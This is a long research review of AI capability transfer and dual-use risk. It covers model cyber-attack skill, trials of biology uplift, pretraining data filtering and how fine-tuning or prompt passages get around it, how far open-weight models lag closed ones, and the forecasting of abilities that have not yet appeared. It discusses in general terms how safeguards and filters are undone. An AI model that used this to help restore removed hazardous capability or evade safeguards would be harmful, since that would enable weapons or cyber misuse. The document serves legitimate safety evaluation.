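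Beren thinks the main obstacle to other developers gaining this ability is a shortage of good practice tasks, rather than the need for a very large model. In April 2026 he expected open-weight models to reach a similar level within a year. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can already recognize several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. This is only modest support for his forecast, because recognizing a fault that someone else has found may be much easier than locating it in a large program, and exploiting it is harder still.

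Anthropic has meanwhile deliberately widened access to its strongest models. It at first limited Mythos Preview to 11 partner organizations and just over 40 others. By June the model had a successor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as only modestly better at cyber tasks. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic opened an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models and have fewer of their requests blocked.

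### From a written plan to a laboratory

Turning knowledge into harm is harder in biology than in software. Language models already outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but a novice may not know what to ask, or may be unable to apply a correct answer with real equipment.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices to test whether language models help with work in a physical laboratory. They registered their plan in advance and describe the trial as the largest public one of its kind. Earlier studies of hands-on work were rare and often had ten participants or fewer. Of the novices who could use a language model, 5.2% completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

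Those percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so the groups differ by one person. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, which means the models could have cut the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripled it. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, but weak evidence that there was no effect. It also used models from mid-2025, which later ones have clearly surpassed.

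AISI found a much larger effect on written work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with a model's help as well as the internet. AISI checked feasibility in a laboratory. Transformer also mentions internal AISI studies in which novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, which seems to conflict with the trial's result. The studies may have used different tasks, models or amounts of support. Still, a model could easily help more with writing a plan than with carrying it out.

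Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult but published piece of work with a virus. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, each serious enough to ruin the procedure. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 such errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for an earlier group of 10 who used the older Opus 4.5. That the Opus 4.5 group did better than the Opus 4.6 group shows how noisy results from such small groups are, although the Opus 4.5 group also had an extra day. Anthropic had decided beforehand that fewer than 1.8 errors would count as notable, and it stresses that a large gap would remain between even a perfect plan and its execution.

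Anthropic bases its overall judgements on two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

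For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found it hard to be confident about CB-1 and applied strong safeguards. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, mainly because of weak scientific judgement. More than a dozen experts had tried to plan a catastrophe with the model's help. The median expert rated that help 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts complained that the model preferred complicated approaches to simple ones and rarely challenged bad assumptions. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached CB-2 either.

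These are a company's judgements about its own products, and they depend heavily on how it words its thresholds. Anthropic concedes that on a very literal reading of CB-2, Mythos Preview and many other models already give significant help, because they make almost any expert more productive.

### Comparing the domains

Four features seem to account for much of the difference between software and biology. The entries in the table are judgements, not measurements.

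| Domain | Public text to learn from | Automatic marking | Hands-on skill | Equipment or materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Vast, including working programs | Easy | None | A computer |
| Finding and exploiting software faults | Large | Easy in a test system | Little | A computer and access to a target |
| Designing biological sequences | Large, though useful measurements are scarcer | Possible where measurements exist | None for the design itself | A computer and data |
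| Producing a biological weapon | Large on the science, thin on practical technique | Very limited, since results need experiments | High | A laboratory and controlled materials |
| Producing a chemical weapon | Large on the science, thin on practical technique | Very limited | High | A laboratory and controlled materials |

A model can learn a skill faster when there is plenty of public text about it and attempts can be marked automatically. A person can do more with the model's help when the task requires little hands-on skill and few materials. Attacking software meets all four conditions, so a gain in coding can quickly become a practical danger.

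Sequence design offers a rough check on this account because it is a biology task done on a computer, and software can score the results. Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, gave models a small set of laboratory measurements and asked them to predict how well other sequences would work and to design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in this field. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of their results on both parts, and above the 90th percentile on prediction. But the same model could not reliably tell whether a laboratory plan was workable.

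A single task with a legitimate purpose doesn't prove the pattern, but it suggests that "biology" is too broad a category for judging risk. Models may improve at the parts done on a computer almost as fast as they improve at coding, and developers can test those skills just as quickly. Testing whether a model helps someone at a laboratory bench takes longer because it requires trials with people. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were more than six months old.

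## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Testing what a model helps people do in a laboratory takes months, so a developer might prefer a model that never learned the dangerous material. Developers can try to produce one by data filtering, which removes chosen text before pre-training. Filtering could fail because skills transfer between related subjects. A model that has read nothing about weapons or attacking computers has still read a lot of biology and may have read millions of programs. If these related subjects teach most of the dangerous skill, the model could get the rest from a few documents that the filter missed, a small fine-tuning set or a page in the prompt.

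### How filtering works

The developer first decides what to remove. Filtering out all of virology would also remove vaccine research, while filtering out only weapon instructions would leave in most of the science behind them. Software then flags the documents to be filtered. Searching for keywords takes little computing power but is imprecise, since "virus" can mean a disease or a computer program. A small language model trained on labelled examples makes fewer mistakes but needs more computing power. The developer deletes the flagged documents, or blanks out the flagged passages, and may add harmless text to keep the amount of training the same. Finally, the developer compares the filtered model with one trained on the unfiltered collection, both on the removed subject and on everything else.

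Filters miss some dangerous text and remove some harmless text. Suppose a collection of 1 trillion tokens includes 1 billion dangerous ones. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous tokens leaves 50 million in place. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tokens, it removes about 10 billion of them, roughly ten for every dangerous token it catches.

The 50 million that remain could matter, since Qwen 2.5 Coder learned a fair amount of the programming language MoonBit from far fewer. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

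### Biology as a test case

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered data. They wanted to remove "biothreat proxy knowledge", fairly harmless facts close to those that a maker of biological weapons would need. One test question is which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

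The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every document in the whole collection that contained at least two of those terms. More than 91% contained fewer and were kept. A classifier could then separate the target material from ordinary biology among the flagged documents. In the main stage of pre-training, however, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.42% of the total. They compared the two methods only in a short final stage, where dropping every flagged document removed 9.36% of documents and using the classifier removed 4.96%. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

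The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge was a poor measure, because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, when chance is 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and made a second version that doesn't show the model the choices. The filtered models scored at about chance on the second version. They showed no apparent loss in common sense or in subjects outside biology.

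The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using 305 million tokens of scientific text on the subject. The filtering remained effective throughout 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards that developers add after pre-training typically fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning the models on unrelated text didn't give them the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not much, because anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good text to be the bigger obstacle. The documents and test questions they used cost their makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

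Filtering gave almost no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of such passages, helped, but no combination they tested withstood every attack. A person who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, which reduces the danger, but a capable model could combine passages that a novice wouldn't understand. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien has since warned companies against treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

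### Other filters and larger models

Anthropic's first published results were much weaker. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with chance at 25%. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the test had little room to show an effect. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge didn't fall significantly.

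The classifier that did best on artificial examples was a large model following written instructions. Chen, Tucker and colleagues used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, but the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filtering. The artificial examples may have been too unlike real web pages, so a filter's high score on them does not guarantee that it will reduce a model's knowledge of weapons.

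Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens, which lets a developer keep the rest of a document. They removed medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, that fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

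The figure of 7,000 is less reliable than the figure of 30. In this kind of experiment, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the smallest model needed about 1/870 as much computation as the largest. The researchers seem to have reached 7,000 by extending their curve to models smaller than any they trained. It is clearer that the effect of filtering grows with model size, because this happened with both kinds of filtering.

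Larger models could also relearn the subject with fewer tokens, relative to the computation used for pre-training. This agrees with the effective-data law for prose and Python, in which larger models benefit more from their earlier training. At 1.8 billion parameters, relearning after token removal still took 13 times as many tokens as it did after "unlearning", a method meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. So as models grow, the gap that a filter leaves may widen, while closing it may take less training relative to pre-training. No one has checked either trend near the size of leading models.

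Rathi and Radford trained two models to refuse health questions but answer others. The one whose training data had been filtered by token removal refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one. This is evidence against the objection that a model needs to know about a danger to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. But it could not distinguish well between two branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily make it refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

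### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

A model can't work out from general biology which mutations a particular experiment produced. It has to learn them from documents that report the result, and there are usually few of these. Similarly, Barnett's experiments with an invented encyclopedia showed that more general pre-training could replace almost none of the missing text. Where transfer is weak, filtering out the few documents that contain a piece of information removes most of what the model could have learned about it.

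Skills don't come from such a small set of sources. Ruis and colleagues found the method for slope problems in several different documents. A model trained without any pages about slopes would still learn division, coordinates and how to work in steps.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxic behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge. Rudeness, for example, requires only ordinary words and a hostile purpose.

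Knowledge and skill are not always easy to separate in a test. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on false statements about the removed subject, hoping to make the models even less useful to an attacker. This often raised their test scores instead. The researchers think the text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, although it taught them nothing true.

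### Is code too useful to remove?

One argument against filtering out cybersecurity material is that customers want models that program, so a developer would have to keep ordinary code and remove only the part about security. But readers can learn where a fault was from a note that explains how it was fixed, and defenders need to understand attacks. Even a perfect filter might achieve little if a model can learn most cybersecurity skills from ordinary code.

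Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the most direct test so far. Anthropic and the firm AE Studio added separate groups of neurons to a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. When the model trained on cybersecurity text, only the cybersecurity group could change, though the model could still use its general knowledge to make predictions. The developer can later delete any combination of these groups, so one training run yields 16 different models.

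Deleting a group worked about as well as filtering out its subject from the start, and it didn't reduce general performance. This held for models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the effect grew with size. Restoring the knowledge with a small amount of text was also about as hard as it was after filtering. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, because it shows that a developer can separate at least some of what a model learns about security from the rest of what it learns.

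But Anthropic measured only how well the models predicted text. A model that has never seen a vulnerability notice will predict its terms and layout badly, yet it might still detect that a program fails to check its input. Similarly, models new to the programming language MoonBit mostly lacked its notation rather than the logic of programming. A model could therefore predict text on a removed subject much worse and still have most of the underlying ability. Anthropic says that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

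Removing security texts would probably affect a model's ability to exploit software faults more than its ability to find them. It might do little to stop the model from finding faults, because that is close to ordinary programming, but it could keep the model from learning to exploit them. Even then, the model could learn to exploit faults by practicing during reinforcement learning, whereas it can't learn unpublished facts about a virus through practice.

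A model can also get some of the necessary facts after training. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Filtering the training data could not have removed these fixes, because they were published after the model was trained.

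*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists separating offensive from defensive security among the unsolved problems and raises the question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. Training a strong coding model without security texts would help with both. A model like talkie-1930-coder can't replace that experiment, because leaving out everything written since 1930 removes far more than security texts.

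### When anyone can continue the training

Transfer within a model most directly affects the spread of capabilities between people when the model is open-weight. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block requests. Once the parameters are public, anyone who can pay for the remaining training can add what the company left out.

OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an outsider who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

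After the extra training, the model performed below OpenAI's closed model o3 overall, and OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of risk in both areas. The training greatly improved several biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and it did about as well as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organization. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released version on most biology tests.

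These results are reassuring about gpt-oss-120b, but open-weight models have since improved. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, compared with 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b. A similar study of a current open-weight model could reach a different conclusion, because a stronger starting model may need less extra training to reach a dangerous level.

Wallace and colleagues also provide some evidence about filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several collections of biology data. It had not reduced the biology data for o4-mini, a closed model that is about as good on general tests. The two models did about equally well on biology once neither refused to answer. Halving a large amount of data is a much milder step than removing it, so this result doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues.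 The models may also have differed in ways that hid an effect of the filtering.

Outsiders can rarely make even this comparison. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, says the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about what they filter. Published accounts are often general. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but defers filters for specific harms.

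If one company filters a subject out of its training data and a competitor then publishes an equally capable model without that filter, anyone who wants that knowledge will use the competitor's model. How much a filter limits access therefore depends partly on how quickly unfiltered open-weight models catch up.

### How far open models lag

Researchers measure this delay by asking how long ago the best closed models were as capable as today's best open ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. That lag was equivalent to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

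In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the delay for two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, using the institute's narrow cyber tasks and the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and in the simulated attack it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

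| Estimate | What it measures | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
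| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, an attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek's model did worse than an older Claude model that was not among the best of its time.

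These delays are uncertain. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This may be because developers tune their models for well-known tests or because test material leaked into the training data. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the most out of them. It also cautions that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match the later jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly behind the strongest closed US models.

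The delays measure how long capabilities take to spread between developers. They provide little evidence about whether learning one skill improves a model at another. An open-weight developer may catch up by buying more chips, collecting better data, copying published methods or training on a stronger model's answers. All of these could work even if learning to write prose or code did not also teach a model to attack computers.

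Epoch AI estimates that open models are four months behind in general ability and six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If the ability to attack software came automatically with general ability, the two delays should be about the same, so the difference might mean that cyber skill also needs special data or practice. But the two estimates come from different months and different models, and open models are just as far behind on furniture assembly as on cyber tasks.

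Distillation could also delay the spread of some skills more than others. AISI and CAISI jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. A student model learns most directly what its teacher's answers cover, and a closed model that refuses to write attacks gives it few examples to learn from. If this is right, restricting one company's model can slow the spread of a skill to other companies' models, even though it removes nothing from their training data.

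## Predicting and testing for skills a model has not yet shown

If a model solves no problems on a technical test, an evaluator can conclude that this model, prompted in this way, seldom or never solves problems like these. The score doesn't show whether a better prompt or some extra training would change the result.

GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems, but Codex, which OpenAI made by training the same family of models on code, solved 28.8%. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Codex again on correct, self-contained functions, which resemble the test problems more closely than ordinary Python files do. This version solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with up to 100. A 2020 report that GPT-3 couldn't write such functions would have been correct, but it would have been a poor basis for predicting what OpenAI could do with the same design a year later.

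A score of zero is an imprecise measurement even of the current model. A model that fails one attempt at each of 164 problems could still have an average success rate of up to 1.8% on similar problems (the upper end of a 95% interval). More attempts narrow the range. GPT models of about 3 billion parameters stayed near zero on HumanEval even with 100 attempts at each problem, so bad luck doesn't explain their failure.

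A score of zero can also mislead because the prompt or tools didn't bring out the skill. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, wrote few correct programs in the new language Cangjie until it could search the manual and run its code. The marking may also hide partial progress, if a model that gets most of a task right scores the same as one that gets none of it right. Or the model may need only a little more training, as Qwen 2.5 Coder did with MoonBit.

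GPT-3 is only a weak example of the last of these. Codex trained on 100 billion tokens, a third as many as GPT-3 saw in pre-training, and models trained from scratch on the same code did just as well. Codex's success therefore shows that GPT-3's design could learn to program, but it is little evidence of how close GPT-3 itself already was.

### Abrupt abilities and all-or-nothing marking

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. If abilities really appear like this, we can't use small models' scores of zero to predict how the next larger model will do.

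One of their cases shows how easily researchers can misread such a failure. In the Word in Context test, a model must say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when its prompt included one example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's larger PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without a major change in design.

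Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come mostly from the marking. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the marker gives credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent,

success rate ≈ p^L

The table applies this to a 10-step task. The last column gives the chance that a model fails all 100 such tasks in a test.

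| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Chance of scoring zero out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 80% | 11% | Almost none |
| 95% | 60% | Almost none |

On a ten-step task where every step must be right, going from 50% to 60% accuracy per step is real progress, but the test probably wouldn't show it. Going from 80% to 95% looks like a breakthrough because success on the whole task rises from about 11% to about 60%. This calculation treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true of real tasks, but it matched the pattern they found in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did slightly better than chance. They also found that over 92% of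 the emergent abilities claimed for one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They found that on six emergent tasks, small models' loss improved as the models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. But they thought scoring methods only partly explained the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which have no chain of steps to get right.

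For those questions, Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer (lower is better). *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that this score can improve when the model has learned nothing about the questions. If the correct options are evenly spread, a model that always puts 70% on option A and 10% on each of the other three has an average score of 1.02. A model that always puts 25% on every option gets a better score, 0.75, although it ignores the question too. So a smooth curve in the Brier score may be as misleading as an abrupt curve in another metric.

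Another explanation is that large models are better at learning from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed new abilities to in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. In that case, jumps on many different tests could reflect improvement in one general skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

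Evaluators can score a model on each step of a task as well as on the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished AISI's simulated network attack, but it completed half the steps on average. Compared with its success rate of zero, that average was a much better warning that a later model might finish. Evaluators still need to score whether a model finishes, because an attack that stops one step short usually does no harm.

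### Fine-tuning weak models to forecast strong ones

Partial marks don't help if a model makes no visible progress on any step, but fine-tuning can. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker pre-trained models than prompting alone does, and that more fine-tuning examples make it appear in still weaker ones.

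They took snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model during pre-training and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. For each number, D, they estimated E, the pre-training loss at which performance starts to rise above chance, and fitted the curve

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The result is a forecast of how good a model must be at predicting text before it can do the task without fine-tuning. They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

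The forecasts were accurate on all four tests, but they didn't reach far ahead. For general knowledge and simple mathematics, the method worked with models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear. For everyday reasoning and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, it needed models trained with at least about half. PaLM succeeded on Word in Context with roughly ten times the computation of a smaller version that had failed, so a forecaster using this method might well have missed it.

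Snell and colleagues also tried their method on APPS, a difficult programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. They used the effect of fine-tuning to estimate that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no Llama 2 model of that size to check the estimate. Llama 2's pre-training data also included some code, so the forecast concerns a skill that was weak rather than absent.

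It is unclear why this works. Fine-tuning might bring out an ability the model already has in some hidden form, or it might speed up learning that more pre-training would also have produced. An evaluator who only wants to know what someone could soon do with the model doesn't need to decide which is true. If a few hundred examples lift the model's score well above chance, the original score of zero made the skill seem further off than it was.

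### Predicting one skill from others

Evaluators can also estimate an untested skill from the ones they have tested. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They found that a single factor, a weighted sum of the test scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and that three such factors together accounted for about 97%. The first is close to an average of all the tests, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

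Ruan and colleagues used these factors to predict performance on harder tasks, fitting an S-shaped curve to weaker models and checking it on stronger ones. The curve predicted several abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and was much more accurate than predictions based on the amount of training computation. The researchers also published predictions in advance and later checked them on 20 new models, a stricter test than most work of this kind uses. In a separate analysis, they used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would do at tasks that require many actions in a row. Programming scores carried a lot of weight in that prediction. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the analysis held back only one or two top models for testing.

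Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to many more tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which places models and tests on one scale. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. Models that have taken several tests link those tests together, so two models can be compared even if they have no test in common. Epoch AI now combines 41 tests in this way.

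The formula also shows why a score of zero gives so little information. With a slope of 0.2, a model 30 points below a test's difficulty would score about 0.2%, and a model 60 points below would score practically nothing. Both would probably get zero out of 100, even though the 30-point gap between them is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150). Epoch AI warns that scores near 0% or 100% don't distinguish well between models, and that a specialized model can have a low index but be very capable in its own field. A low index is therefore weak evidence that a model fine-tuned for one technical job is safe.

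A single number also leaves out differences between developers. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest factor explains only about half of the variation in a newer set of tests. The second factor is barely distinguishable from noise, but it has a clear pattern. Models that score high on it, such as Anthropic's Claude models, tend to be better at long tasks with tools and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), also found that Claude models do relatively well at software, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. The number of factors depends partly on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found three and another only one.

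### Correlation between models is not transfer within one

Across the tests that Epoch AI compared, the median rank correlation was 0.73, and it was nearly as high between tests from different fields (0.68) as within a field (0.79). Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so any two tests that cover a wide span of years will rank models similarly, even if learning one skill doesn't teach the others.

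Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs its own training, but customers want all the skills and developers pay for that training. Epoch AI regards Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world.

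Experiments on a single model show that correlations between skills can be badly misleading. Huan and colleagues' two best methods of teaching a model mathematics, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, raised its competition score by similar amounts, but reinforcement learning improved its programming and fine-tuning worsened it. Someone who knew only the mathematics scores would have predicted similar programming scores for the two versions of the model.

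Some useful predictions don't require transfer at all.

| Prediction | Does it depend on transfer? |
|---|---|
| A leading developer's next general model will be better at both coding and cyber tasks | No, if the developer keeps training on material for both |
| A model with a high general index will do well on a new test of a familiar kind | No, if its training resembles that of the models behind the index |
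| Practice at mathematics alone will improve a model's programming | Yes |
| A model that has read no code will need fewer programs to learn from because it has read prose | Yes |

The index is therefore least reliable for unusual models, such as one with a subject filtered out of its training data. A curve fitted to web-trained models would have predicted too high a coding score for talkie from its basic language scores.

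### Task lengths in different fields

Two skills can improve at similar rates while one remains years behind the other. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that the best models complete on half of their attempts. In software, mathematics competitions and science questions, that length was 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. For tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web page, it was 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

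A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use is nearly two years behind, which agrees with METR's reading. Tesla's self-driving system was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

An evaluator in early 2025 could therefore have expected models to improve quickly at computer use, but would have been badly wrong to infer their skill at it from their skill at programming. One possible cause of the gap is inaccurate mouse clicking, since models don't practise clicking when they write code. Inaccurate clicks were involved in 75% of failures on one computer-use test.

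These estimates are rough, and many of the tests had no measured human times. METR also notes that the tests nearly always take few resources to run and mark, which makes it easy to improve on them through reinforcement learning, so the fields with good data may be the ones where progress is fastest. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

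### How developers and the EU decide when and how to test

Companies have to decide when to test their models despite this uncertainty. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computation. They also required one after six months of progress in fine-tuning and prompting, because people can learn to get more out of an unchanged model. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so these thresholds may no longer apply.

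The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* rely on early-warning tests. Each test has an alert threshold below the dangerous level, which should leave time to act before a model reaches it. The first version, from 2024, set a goal of testing again after each sixfold increase in effective compute.

Snell and colleagues' results suggest that such intervals are not especially cautious. On two of their four tests, they could predict only about one doubling of computation ahead, so an ability could appear between two rounds of testing without warning from this method. The comparison is loose because effective compute isn't the same as raw computation and the companies also use other evidence.

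Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators should use the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the parameters, evaluators should also fine-tune the model, as the company did with gpt-oss. This extra step makes sense because a company can't control how outsiders train a model once its parameters are public.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) commits signatories that develop the most capable models to running lighter tests at trigger points during development, which they may define by time, computation or stage of training. In full evaluations, they must use methods that match those of realistic misusers, such as fine-tuning, to draw out what the model can do. They must also leave a safety margin, whose size the code does not specify, for abilities that the tests missed and for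 later improvements.

Companies have sometimes acted on a risk before they were sure of it, as OpenAI did with the cyber risk of GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic did with the biological risk of Claude Mythos Preview.

### A checklist, tried on a new programming language

When a model scores zero on a test, an evaluator with little time could ask five questions about the missing skill. The table applies them to a harmless example, Qwen 2.5 Coder's ability to write MoonBit code. The untrained model solved 0.9% of the hard problems.

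| Question | Answer for MoonBit | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model already seen the skill in training? | Hardly at all, since the language is so new | The low score reflects missing material |
| How near is it to skills the model has? | Very near, since the model writes many other languages | It may need only the notation |
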